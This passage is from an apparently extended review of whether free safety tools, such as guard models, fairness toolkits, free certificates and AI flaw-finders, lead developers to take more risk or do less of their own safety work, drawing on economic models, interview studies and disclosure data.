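Trammell uses a simple model to show how far compensation can go. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work. The developer does none, which rules out crowding out by assumption, and chooses C, a measure of how capable its product is or how widely it deploys it. The probability P of avoiding a disaster is

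P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers P, and more safety work raises it if C is held fixed. The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a disaster and C + k if there isn't, so k is the value of avoiding disaster when C is zero. Trammell's running example is an AI laboratory that might cause an existential catastrophe, but he notes that the same function could describe anyone deploying anything. For the tenants' company, the disaster might be a scandal that closes the business, and k might be the value of staying in business with a harmless product that only lists the addresses of advice centres.

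The developer maximises P(C + k). One more unit of capability raises the payoff from success by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of success by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops adding capability when the two are equal, so

C = S − k and P = e^(−1 + k/S)

whenever S is greater than k. If S is k or less, the developer sets C to zero and P is 1. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with C capped at 3.

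| Safety work S | C with no cap | P with no cap | C capped at 3 | P with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

With no cap, every increase in safety work beyond S = 1 makes disaster more likely. When S rises from 2 to 4, the developer raises C from 1 to 3. If it had left C at 1, P would have risen to 0.78, but P instead falls to 0.47. The developer is acting in its own interest, since its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but users who bear much of the harm and get little of the benefit are worse off.

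Trammell explains the result by pointing out that safety work lets the developer build more capability at the same risk. If S doubles, the developer can double C without changing P. If k is zero, it does exactly that, and P stays at 0.37 however much safety work outsiders do. A developer with a positive k has something to lose, so it starts out more cautious and then more than doubles C when S doubles, which raises P. More safety work lowers P only if k is negative, meaning that the developer would rather have the disaster than do without the product.

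Aviation is an example of the first stage. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Early safety improvements made flying worth the risk, so more people flew and the total number of crashes rose.

A developer may overestimate how much safety work has been done, just as it can overestimate a guard model. If it believes there has been twice as much as there really has, it chooses C = 2S − k. With S at 2, it then sets C to 3 instead of 1, and P is 0.22 instead of 0.61. Overestimating by a constant factor makes the product more dangerous at each level of S, but whether further safety work helps or hurts still depends on k.

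### Where the gains from risk run out

In the model so far, a developer can always get more value by taking more risk. In practice, a company eventually runs out of features worth adding. With the cap in the table, C reaches its limit of 3 when S reaches 4, which is the cap plus k. Beyond that point, the company can't trade extra safety for capability, so P starts to rise. P doesn't return to 0.61, its level at S = 2, until S reaches 6. In this example, users are worse off with a mediocre safeguard than with a weak one, but better off with a very good one.

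Trammell finds the sharp turn at the cap implausible and expects a little compensation to remain even in very safe systems. He also suggests that distance from the cap explains why racing differs from ordinary driving. A slightly faster racing driver is much more likely to win, while an airline that flew as recklessly as possible would save its passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

For some harms that guard models cover, a small developer has almost nothing to gain by taking more risk. The tenants' company can't attract customers by letting its chatbot insult them. But if it had a guard, it might open the chatbot to anonymous visitors, whom it had kept out for fear of abuse.

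Other additions are worth much more. The company could let the chatbot read leases, then draft letters to landlords, then file court papers for tenants, and each step would attract customers and create new ways to fail. Tenancy law has only so many such steps, so the gains for this product are limited at any given time. But the limit rises when a frontier laboratory releases a more capable model or the company moves into immigration or debt advice, so a small company that has reached its limit may not stay there.

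The value of k matters too. A start-up about to run out of money has little to lose from a scandal, so its k is near zero and it will release a product however weak the safeguards are. In the model, better safeguards can't make such a company's product more dangerous overall, because they leave P unchanged until the company reaches its cap and raise it after that. More safety work lowers P only for a developer that values what it already has, such as an established firm that has withheld a product for years because it seemed too dangerous.

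Compensation also requires a developer to be holding something back. A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI developers were, and thought they might carry on "approximately full steam ahead". Trammell replied in 2024 that he too saw little restraint, but that this had a good chance of changing as systems became more useful and more dangerous. Many smaller developers probably fit the commenter's description. If a ten-person company already ships each feature as soon as it works, a guard model can't make it release anything sooner, so the protection reduces risk with nothing to offset it.

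The effect on risk also depends on which version of the product a safeguard protects. Trammell recommends work that makes the system a developer was going to release anyway much safer, but not the riskier one it was holding back. A guard that screens typed messages roughly fits this description, since it does little to make a chatbot that files court papers safer. But a manager who thinks of the guard as general protection may approve the filing feature because of it.

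Developers also take time to respond to a new safeguard, and users get its full benefit until developers release a more ambitious product. A study that measured harm a month after companies installed a guard model could therefore find a clear improvement and miss the later increase in risk.

### When rivals respond too

Stafford and colleagues studied compensation in a race between two states for a decisive military or political advantage. In each round of their model, a state can wait and learn more about the technology, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which the paper calls enmity.

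In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The states' choices depend on the risk of disaster each time one deploys its most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20 percent, both wait while one is ahead. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the leader deploys a cautious version and the laggard waits. Below about 17 percent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

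Suppose a safety advance cuts the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 percent. Under the paper's other assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Further advances reduce that chance, but it is still about 5 percent when the risk per deployment has fallen to 5 percent.

Safety advances are less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because rivals who badly want to win will already be deploying dangerous versions and have little caution left to give up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of a safety advance when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. The paper is a preliminary draft about states, and two companies selling legal chatbots don't face a shared catastrophe. However, its result about safety advances also holds in a version of the model where a disaster mainly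 harms whoever caused it, which is closer to the position of a company with a faulty product.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens when competitors get cheaper computing power. Each competitor divides its computing between performance, which helps it win, and safety. Let α measure how quickly safety improves with computing, β how quickly performance does, and θ how much harder a better-performing system is to make safe. Doubling a competitor's computing for both purposes multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ).

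If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, that factor is 0.84, so the odds get worse even though the competitor has doubled its computing for safety. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19 and the odds improve. In the paper's simulations, when identical competitors all pay less for computing, safety falls if θ is greater than α/β and rises if θ is smaller.

A government or charity might try to avoid this problem by subsidising only the most careful competitor. That generally works if the subsidy is so large that nobody else can keep up. A smaller subsidy can also improve safety more than the same subsidy for a rival would, if the recipient takes safety far more seriously and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a competitor that is only somewhat more careful often reduces safety. The subsidy puts the careful competitor ahead, its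 rival cuts corners on safety to catch up, and the careful one may be unable to offset the added risk. In one scenario, one competitor believed it would lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival believed it would, yet halving the price of computing for the less careful rival always produced more safety than doing so for the careful one. The researchers observed these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove them in general.

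Computing power can improve either performance or safety, whereas a guard model doesn't make a chatbot more capable, though the staff time it saves can. If the tenants' company cuts two weeks of testing and spends them on the lease feature, crowding out has made the extra risk possible. The finding about helping one careful competitor has less bearing on free tools, because rivals can usually download the same guard. It would matter more if only some of them had the engineers or hardware to run it.

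### A race between paired participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports the best recent experiment on this kind of racing. The researchers recruited people online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units.

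Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which erased all their earnings from the task. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk, measured before the race, didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

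They then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to their rivals. If two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were ahead also seemed more cautious. After both had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. But this second pattern was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading either pattern as cause and effect. The game's rules may also explain part of the second pattern, since a player who was far behind and expected to lose could choose Unsafe with little fear of a setback.

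Nobody in the experiment received a free safety tool, and its main findings are about competitive position. The comparison between the 60 and 90 percent groups comes closest to testing risk compensation, because the same choice was less dangerous in the 60 percent group. Strong compensation would have produced more Unsafe choices in that group, and there was no sign of that. But the prize was worth as much as fifty rounds in which both players chose Unsafe, so it may have mattered more to participants than the difference in risk.

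### Releases that depended on a safeguard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable. Trammell suggests that it may therefore have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is a conjecture, and it concerns a method that laboratories apply to their own models.

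None of these studies documents a developer justifying a release by pointing to an available guard model. A public statement that only listed the guard among a product's safeguards would be weak evidence, because the company might have released the product anyway. A launch review record would be much more convincing if it showed that a manager had refused to release the lease feature, then approved it when the only change was that an engineer had installed Llama Guard.

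## What did practitioners do when given a ready-made toolkit?

Companies rarely publish launch records like that, but researchers have watched practitioners work before and after getting a free tool. The study that comes closest to testing displacement is about fairness toolkits, free code libraries for finding and reducing bias in a model's predictions. The toolkits calculate metrics such as how often the model is wrong about women compared with men, and include methods for reducing such differences.

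Large companies give away both fairness toolkits and guard models, an engineer can get either running within hours, and both cover only the part of a problem that their makers chose to define. But a guard model runs unattended, while a fairness toolkit is useless until somebody picks a metric, runs it and interprets the result. In this respect a fairness toolkit is more like garak or an evaluation suite, and people are more likely to learn something from using it than from using a guard model. So even if fairness toolkits lead developers to do more fairness work, guard models may not lead them to do more safety work. If developers treat a fairness toolkit as a formality, though, they will probably treat a guard model the same way.

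### Before and after a tutorial

For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 people who build or evaluate machine-learning models. Eleven had experience with Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, and nine with IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). The other ten had never worked on fairness in practice.

All 30 participants first explained aloud how they would investigate a hospital's data and build a model to predict which patients would return within 30 days. The 20 experienced users had their toolkit available and did only this task. The ten newcomers worked without a toolkit, then had a tutorial on either Fairlearn or AIF360 and used that toolkit in a second task, which was to predict which of an insurer's customers would use a lot of medical care. The researchers could therefore compare how the newcomers worked with and without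 a toolkit, and compare them with the experienced users.

Balayn and colleagues had also planted problems in the data. In the hospital's records, they made patients' region closely match their race, so a model could discriminate by race without using the race column. In the insurer's records, they deleted body weights mainly from women's entries, so anyone who took the routine step of dropping incomplete records would end up with too few women. No metric could resolve other problems, such as whether an insurer should set prices from these predictions at all.

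Before the tutorial, the newcomers didn't naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whom the model might treat unfairly, weighed fairness metrics against accuracy and suggested remedies, though sometimes only superficially. One said that seeing the toolkit work had made them realise "there's bias everywhere". Another imagined running a quick check at work, noticing something unexpected and deciding to explore it. This is how crowding in should work, with a short first test leading to a longer investigation, but the participant was describing a hypothetical case.

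The experienced users mostly valued the toolkits for saving time and for explaining results to colleagues who couldn't code.

The toolkits had no visible effect on attention to wider harms, including the insurer's use of the predictions, data labelers' working conditions, and models' energy use. Learning to measure bias didn't prompt newcomers to question the insurer's project, and there was no sign that it distracted anyone from doing so.

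Some participants developed what the paper calls a checkbox habit. Six of the ten newcomers took the toolkit at face value, as did four of the nine participants with moderate experience and two of the eleven with the most. They ran every metric without considering what each meant, and approved the model once certain figures, often picked arbitrarily, looked good enough. One said that if a toolkit implemented the techniques correctly, "I have faith in it".

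Running two fairness metrics and reporting the better-looking result does not test whether a model is fair. Suppose 30 of 100 patients in one group and 10 of 100 in another will return to the hospital, and a model flags exactly those 40 people. A metric that compares error rates finds no unfairness, because the model makes no errors, but one that compares how often the model flags people in each group finds a large gap, 30 percent against 10. Which metric matters depends on what the hospital does with the flagged patients, and the toolkit contains no information about that.

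Just over half of the more experienced participants worried about this sort of misuse. One said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". Another held almost the opposite view, that the toolkits' main benefit was to make people realise how difficult fairness is by offering so many conflicting options.

The fall in face-value use from six in ten to two in eleven suggests that people become more critical with practice, but the experienced group may have been keener from the start. Balayn and colleagues recruited partly through the toolkits' own Discord and Slack channels, and someone who installed Fairlearn once and then forgot about it would be unlikely to be there.

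The newcomers' improvement is also hard to attribute to the toolkits alone. The tutorial taught them what algorithmic fairness was as well as how to use the software, and no group did the second task without the tutorial. An interviewer also asked them to explain their choices. Newcomers said the conversation had helped more than the toolkit, and one said their view had changed "more after this discussion altogether". A developer who downloads a free tool at work gets no such conversation, so the tool by itself would probably help less.

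### Deadlines, colleagues and training

Participants who used the same toolkit behaved very differently from one another, while Fairlearn users and AIF360 users thought about harms in much the same way. Balayn and colleagues therefore looked for explanations in the participants and their workplaces.

One of the clearest differences among participants was whom they had talked to. All ten who had spent time with fairness researchers or interdisciplinary teams chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without thinking about its meaning, as did 70 percent of the newcomers. General experience helped too. Three people with long experience of machine learning but no background in fairness compared the model's results across groups of patients unprompted, without knowing that a standard metric for this existed. A participant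 trained in industrial design wanted to map the hospital's existing process first, to see where a model would fit and how staff would use it.

Employers had a more basic influence because they controlled practitioners' time. One participant told Balayn and colleagues, "Everybody has deadlines and this is going to add to the work." Many said their organisations set no requirements about harm and left it unclear who was responsible. Some did the work as volunteers. Even those who found a problem could often only report it, since whoever had requested the model decided whether to use it. Another participant had suggested in a job interview that a music service should recommend music worth listening to, and the manager replied that these were idealistic thoughts and the company was all about revenue.

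A toolkit makes it easier to find a problem, but fixing one may take days that only a manager can grant. In the earlier model, a company like this wants very little protection, and cheaper tests won't get it to want much more. However, participants described their employers from memory, and the hospital and the insurer in the tasks had no managers to argue with. The researchers also say that their design can't establish which factors caused the differences. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) again reported 30 interviews in which developers' concerns and practices followed no common standard, but it didn't measure the effect of a toolkit.

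A larger survey seems to contradict the finding about employers. *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase et al., 2024) asked 181 software practitioners why they used fairness toolkits. Expecting a toolkit to work well was the best predictor of intending to use one, and habit was the best predictor of actual use. Ease of use and employer support were not statistically significant predictors of intention or use.

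The two studies measured different things, though. Voria and colleagues would count a data scientist who opens AIF360 every week out of habit as an adopter, even if that person accepts its figures without question. Their survey gave priority to people who already knew fairness toolkits well. Most of them had presumably learned to use one before the survey, so it can't show how much the effort of learning deters beginners. The result about habit is also less informative than it looks, because people who say they use a toolkit habitually will naturally say they use it often.

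### Changing the problem to fit the tool

In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. All of them had run into fairness problems at work. They first built a model on their own, using data on Portuguese secondary-school pupils, to help teachers allocate extra tutoring. They then spent about half an hour exploring the toolkits while thinking aloud.

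Seven participants had set the task up as regression, or predicting a number such as a grade. Both toolkits offered better support for classification, or sorting pupils into categories, and five of the seven switched to it. One explained that this made it easier to follow Fairlearn's example. A school could use predicted grades to rank pupils by need, but a pass-or-fail prediction doesn't distinguish a pupil who just misses the mark from one who is failing badly. Switching to suit the toolkit may therefore have made the model less useful for allocating tutoring. Only two people objected to letting the software determine how they defined the problem.

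The company behind the tenants' chatbot would be doing the same thing if it let Llama Guard's categories decide what its safety policy covered.

Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through the implications of the choice of metric or sensitive attribute. But some of the poor practice began before they used the toolkits, when seven participants preparing the data tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as the pupil's sex. This often fails because other columns can reveal the same information, which none of the seven considered. These participants were doing little expert work that the toolkits could have displaced.

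A few people wanted to build on the toolkits instead. One, who worked on a recommendation system that neither toolkit covered, looked through AIF360's code for a starting point for new methods. Cohen and Levinthal would predict this response from someone who already knows the subject. It would have been much harder with a tool whose code users couldn't read.

Deng and colleagues also ran an anonymous survey, which 71 people began and only 21 finished. Asked why they might explore a toolkit, 32 of 39 respondents said they wanted to learn about fairness. But 14 of 24 said they would look for the fastest available solution when a fairness problem came up at work, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with one. And 22 of 24 said that demand from stakeholders influenced whether they tested for fairness. If those stakeholders can see only that a safeguard exists,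 as in the housing charity example, the fastest solution will satisfy them.

The toolkits' documentation may encourage a narrow view of ethics work. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, most of them from technology companies. The makers largely presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists, even when they described fairness as a social problem. Many urged users to consult the people a system might harm, but few explained how to find those people or what to do if a manager disagreed. One toolkit promised a report that would rate a model as fair if it passed all the fairness metrics. IBM, by contrast, stated that the metrics in its AIF360 toolkit don't capture the full scope of fairness.

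Wong and colleagues, who studied documents and did not interview users, argue that presenting ethics as something a toolkit can solve may discourage organisations from putting time and money into other approaches. This kind of crowding out would be hard to detect, because the lost work might never have been planned. The interviews by Balayn and colleagues have not supported the argument so far, since attention to wider harms didn't fall, but a two-hour session would be unlikely to reveal a gradual change in what a company funds.

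### Teams that test language models

Research on language-model tools is more recent, and the studies described here don't compare teams before and after they got a tool. They do show what some teams did with the tools available to them, which was often very little.

For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose job included checking whether language-model systems demean social groups or ignore their existence. The participants knew of many public datasets, benchmarks and classifiers, including Llama Guard, but no more than one or two of them had used any given tool. All 12 had rejected some public tools as too general for their product, and many had built their own tests from company data. One team working on workplace software wrote tests based on situations that arise at work, which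 ordinary chat tests didn't cover.

Lack of trust was another obstacle. Half the participants were uneasy about using public benchmarks at all, because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Others had found mislabelled examples, or could not tell how bad a score was.

Free tools didn't replace these teams' own work. But half of them worked at big technology companies, and all had the job of evaluating harm. They could tell when a tool was unsuitable, and they had the time and data to make something better. A ten-person company given the same tool might use it anyway or measure nothing. Harvey and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample, which came from a recruitment drive with a low response rate.

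One of their findings could favour either crowding in or crowding out. Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. "You only have so many hours in a week", one said. A guard model gives a team a way to address threats and abuse, so it could make measuring them seem worthwhile. But the team might then spend less time measuring harms the guard doesn't cover.

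Red-teamers in China were similarly wary of the available tools. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming for generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Of the 15 in the main group, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or badly suited to their needs.

One participant did expand his team's work with a widely available product. His red team needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system, and good examples were scarce. He used ChatGPT to turn each example into many variants. The rest of the team adopted the method, and the red team began to lead exercises that the defending team had previously led. Making tests easier to produce led to more testing. However, ChatGPT isn't a safety tool, and the idea came from someone who already knew what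 he wanted to test.

Ready-made lists, by contrast, may have narrowed testing. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored an assigned set of keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond those words. Ren and colleagues describe this as a culture of compliance in which testers may miss any harm that isn't on the list. A published policy or harm taxonomy could narrow a team's work in the same way. But it isn't clear from the interviews whether, without a list, the social media team would have tested more broadly or wouldn't have existed.

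Here too, the employer's incentives often seemed to matter more than the tools. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to notice it there. In another case, red-teamers found that they could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, and furious managers ordered them to stop the attacks. A better red-teaming kit might have found that weakness sooner, but it wouldn't have made the managers more willing to hear about it.

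The most encouraging result for language-model tools comes from *DialogGuard* (2025), which tested a system that scores chatbot replies in sensitive conversations and explains each score. The system's makers ran the trial with 12 practitioners, including clinical psychologists. The practitioners said DialogGuard's judgements mostly matched their own but also picked out "borderline stuff I might miss", and that the explanations helped them reword their prompts. They already knew what a dangerous conversation looked like, and the trial didn't follow what they did afterwards.

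### Which predictions came closest

The newcomers in the study by Balayn and colleagues did little fairness work without a toolkit and some with one, so they most resemble the developer whose starting cost falls from 12 to 3. The 12 participants who took their toolkit at face value are more like the company that thinks its guard provides 4 units of protection when it provides 1. Several people seem to fit both descriptions, because they started fairness work with the toolkit's help and then had too much confidence in the result.

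The teams that Harvey and colleagues interviewed fit the simple one-developer model. A public tool that didn't suit their product gave them almost no protection, so they had no reason to cut back on their own safety work. The online retailer in China is more like the company that only needs to satisfy a housing charity.

The most worrying case is a careful developer who gets a free tool and stops doing their own safety work, and none of these studies was well suited to detect it. Most of the newcomers had no fairness work to give up. The experienced users did, but they did only one task, with a toolkit already available, so we can't know what they would have done without it. The best evidence could have come from the three people who compared groups of patients on their own initiative, but the paper doesn't trace whether they kept making their own comparisons once they had a toolkit, and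 three people would be too few to answer the question.

The samples probably make the toolkits look better than they would in an ordinary company. Participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues were unpaid volunteers who typically wanted to learn about algorithmic harms or to help research. They also described what they would do without having to delay a launch to do it.

Most importantly, these studies looked at individuals, while companies decide how much testing to pay for. An engineer may finish a tutorial more worried about bias and ask for two more weeks to investigate, but a manager who hears that the company now has a fairness toolkit may decide the extra time is unnecessary.

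## What have free tools done to security work in software?

Companies have used free security tools for decades, and some of what they do with them is public. Anyone can see whether a website encrypts its traffic, and can often see who found a software flaw and when the maker fixed it. With these records, researchers can study whole companies over months or years, whereas participants in the toolkit studies were individuals observed for a session or two.

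### Free certificates

A website that uses HTTPS encrypts the traffic between it and a visitor's browser, so a stranger on the same café network can't read or change it. The site needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted organisation vouches that the site controls its web address. Until the mid-2010s, most owners had to buy a certificate, prove that they controlled the address, install the file by hand and do it all again before it expired. Many small sites never took on the initial expense and work.

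Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, removed nearly all of that cost. A program on the site's server requests a certificate and receives a random string, which it posts at the site's own address. Let's Encrypt checks that the string is there and issues the certificate. The program renews it automatically every couple of months.

According to Mozilla's counts from Firefox, the share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose from a little under 40 percent in late 2015 to 67 percent at the end of 2017 and 81 percent by early 2020. A lower starting cost should produce a rise like this, but site owners were under other pressures too. Google began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in its search results in 2014. In January 2017 its Chrome browser started marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended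 the label to all unencrypted pages.

The timing suggests that Chrome's warnings mattered a lot. The HTTPS share was already rising before Let's Encrypt opened. It rose by less than 10 points in 2016, when certificates were free but the warnings hadn't started, and by about 20 points in 2017. However, the warnings may themselves have depended on free certificates. Browser makers would have found it awkward to label a hobbyist's site insecure if fixing that cost money every year, and Mozilla, which added similar warnings to Firefox, had helped to found Let's Encrypt. We can't use these figures to separate the effect of the warnings from that of free certificates. The figures also mostly reflect the biggest sites, which could always afford a certificate.

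Hosting companies such as WordPress.com obtained certificates for all their customers, so many small sites began protecting their visitors without their owners doing any security work. Similarly, a developer who has never tested anything can give users some protection by installing a guard model. But a certificate works fully on any site, while a guard model's effectiveness depends on the application. A certificate also doesn't fix flaws in the site's own code, and the HTTPS figures don't show whether anyone who got one went on to look for such flaws.

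### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many web servers use to run HTTPS. In April 2014, researchers announced a flaw in it called Heartbleed. To check that a connection was still alive, a browser could send the server a short message and ask for it back. The message included its own length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could therefore send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret key. The flaw had been in released versions for two years, and roughly half a million trusted sites were vulnerable.

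OpenSSL's foundation then received about $2,000 a year in donations, and one person worked on the code full-time. Haese and Peukert, who study open-source software, cite the episode as a sign of how little money and staff such shared components can have.

Only part of this fits the description of crowding out. Relying on OpenSSL was sensible, since a company that wrote its own encryption would almost certainly have done worse. But the shared code lacked inspection, which every user could leave to somebody else, as in the total-effort case of Varian's reliability model. Nobody knows how much the same companies would have inspected a commercial library if they had bought one because OpenSSL didn't exist, and they might not have been allowed to read its code.

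Within weeks, the Linux Foundation responded by setting up a fund to which Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and others each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Google and the OpenBSD project each started their own slimmed-down version of the library. This fits a pattern described in *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), in which security often lags years behind a technology and an industry typically needs a major incident before it starts to correct itself. By 2026, several groups were searching OpenSSL for flaws at once. VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, noted that the security company AISLE had found and fixed one OpenSSL flaw well before another searcher reported it.

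A free component can also attract work when no disaster has prompted it. Haese and Peukert found that Microsoft's move to rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, coincided with an influx of new contributors, more reported flaws and more patches, although many people had expected volunteers to drift away. They then examined 13,740 open-source AI projects and found that contributions from both outsiders and the projects' owners rose after a company joined, and stayed higher over the following year. Companies may prefer to join projects that are already growing quickly, which would explain some of the increase. The finding also concerns people who improve the shared code, whereas most companies that install a guard model only use it.

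The big companies that publish guard models can pay people to maintain them, so the 2014 funding problem is less likely to recur. But products depend on these models in a similar way. An attacker who finds a phrasing that gets past Llama Guard can try it on every product that relies on Llama Guard, and each of those companies may assume that someone else has tested the model.

### Coding with an assistant

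Certificates and encryption libraries do a fixed job, but an AI coding assistant writes part of the product, so the result depends on what the programmer still thinks to ask for and check. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, each with one to five years' experience, then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini assistant. Most chose to write the part of a website that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or repair an upload function that mixed up people's files. The instructions didn't mention security.

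None of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt, although one passage of the paper gives the number who didn't ask as 12. Some had named the relevant kinds of flaw in the interview minutes earlier. Only two people caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit another user's profile by changing a number. The other finished the repair and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, which produced a defence against flooding attacks that he hadn't considered. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had security flaws.

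Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it has to compete with deadlines. "I become lazy with AI tools", one developer admitted. This is subtler than crowding out, because the developers still expected to do the security work later, but during the sessions most of them didn't get round to it. A company that installs a guard model and plans to test the chatbot after launch would be postponing safety work in the same way.

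No group in the study coded without an assistant, so it can't show that the assistant caused the lapses. Developers who write a profile page by hand forget such checks too. One participant said that in his actual job he wouldn't have been satisfied with what he had accepted in the session. Bappy and colleagues call the findings exploratory, and the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since overtaken. An earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which the study cites, compared developers with and without an assistant. Those with one wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure, which is the same mistake as overestimating a guard.

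### A flaw-finder for the largest firms

The best evidence on a whole company's response comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the frontier laboratory that makes the Claude models, launched on 7 April 2026. The project gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that searches a program's code for possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working attack. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The launch partners included Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May.

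*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these 13 recipients with 267 Chinese firms. None of the Chinese firms could have joined, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, seven months before the launch. The data came from the public register that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, a date and usually a credit to its finder, with some entries added from China's own database.

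The method, known as difference-in-differences, asks whether the gap between the two groups changed when the recipients got the model. For firm i in month t, with N disclosed flaws, Mosk estimated

log(1 + N) = α_i + δ_t + β × (recipient with access)

α_i accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and δ_t accounts for changes that affected every firm in a given month. β then measures the extra growth among recipients. The estimate is 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, recipients more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. That is about 36 more flaws a month per firm, from a starting average of 29. High-impact flaws grew the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level.

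| Compared with | Period | Change in recipients' disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | about +120% |
| 27 named Chinese technology firms only | October 2025 to September 2026 | about +90% |
| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | about +40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year early | October 2024 to September 2025 | about −3% |

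The pretend launch is reassuring, because it means the gap wasn't already widening a year earlier. The 40 percent estimate, from the comparison with large firms outside China, is less reassuring, and it is only borderline significant by one of Mosk's two tests. Those firms resemble the recipients more closely than the Chinese firms do, which disclosed on average less than one flaw a month each. But the comparison covers only two months of access. It had to stop in May because Anthropic extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), which Mosk couldn't identify. The effect against the Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months than later. The true effect of the model is probably between 40 and 120 percent. Chinese firms had capable AI tools of their own, so this is the effect of having a better tool than other firms, not of having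 one at all.

The average recipient published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found before it got access, and 32 a month afterwards. There is no sign here that security teams did less of their own work once they had a powerful free tool.

Still, cheaper testing can turn up more flaws even as people spend fewer hours looking for them. Mosk's figures count only flaws, so they would look the same if Microsoft's security engineers had doubled their hours or if half of them had moved to other jobs and left the search to the model.

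### Where the outside researchers went

Large software companies also rely on thousands of independent researchers, who look for flaws in their products and collect a payment, or bounty, for each valid report. These researchers didn't get Mythos, so from April 2026 they were competing with companies that had it.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024, and measured the share of each one's 2024 findings that were in recipients' code. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there than one who had never worked on it. The same researcher reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China. The chance of reporting any flaw in a given month didn't change, so Mosk concludes that these researchers moved to other firms' code rather than leaving the market.

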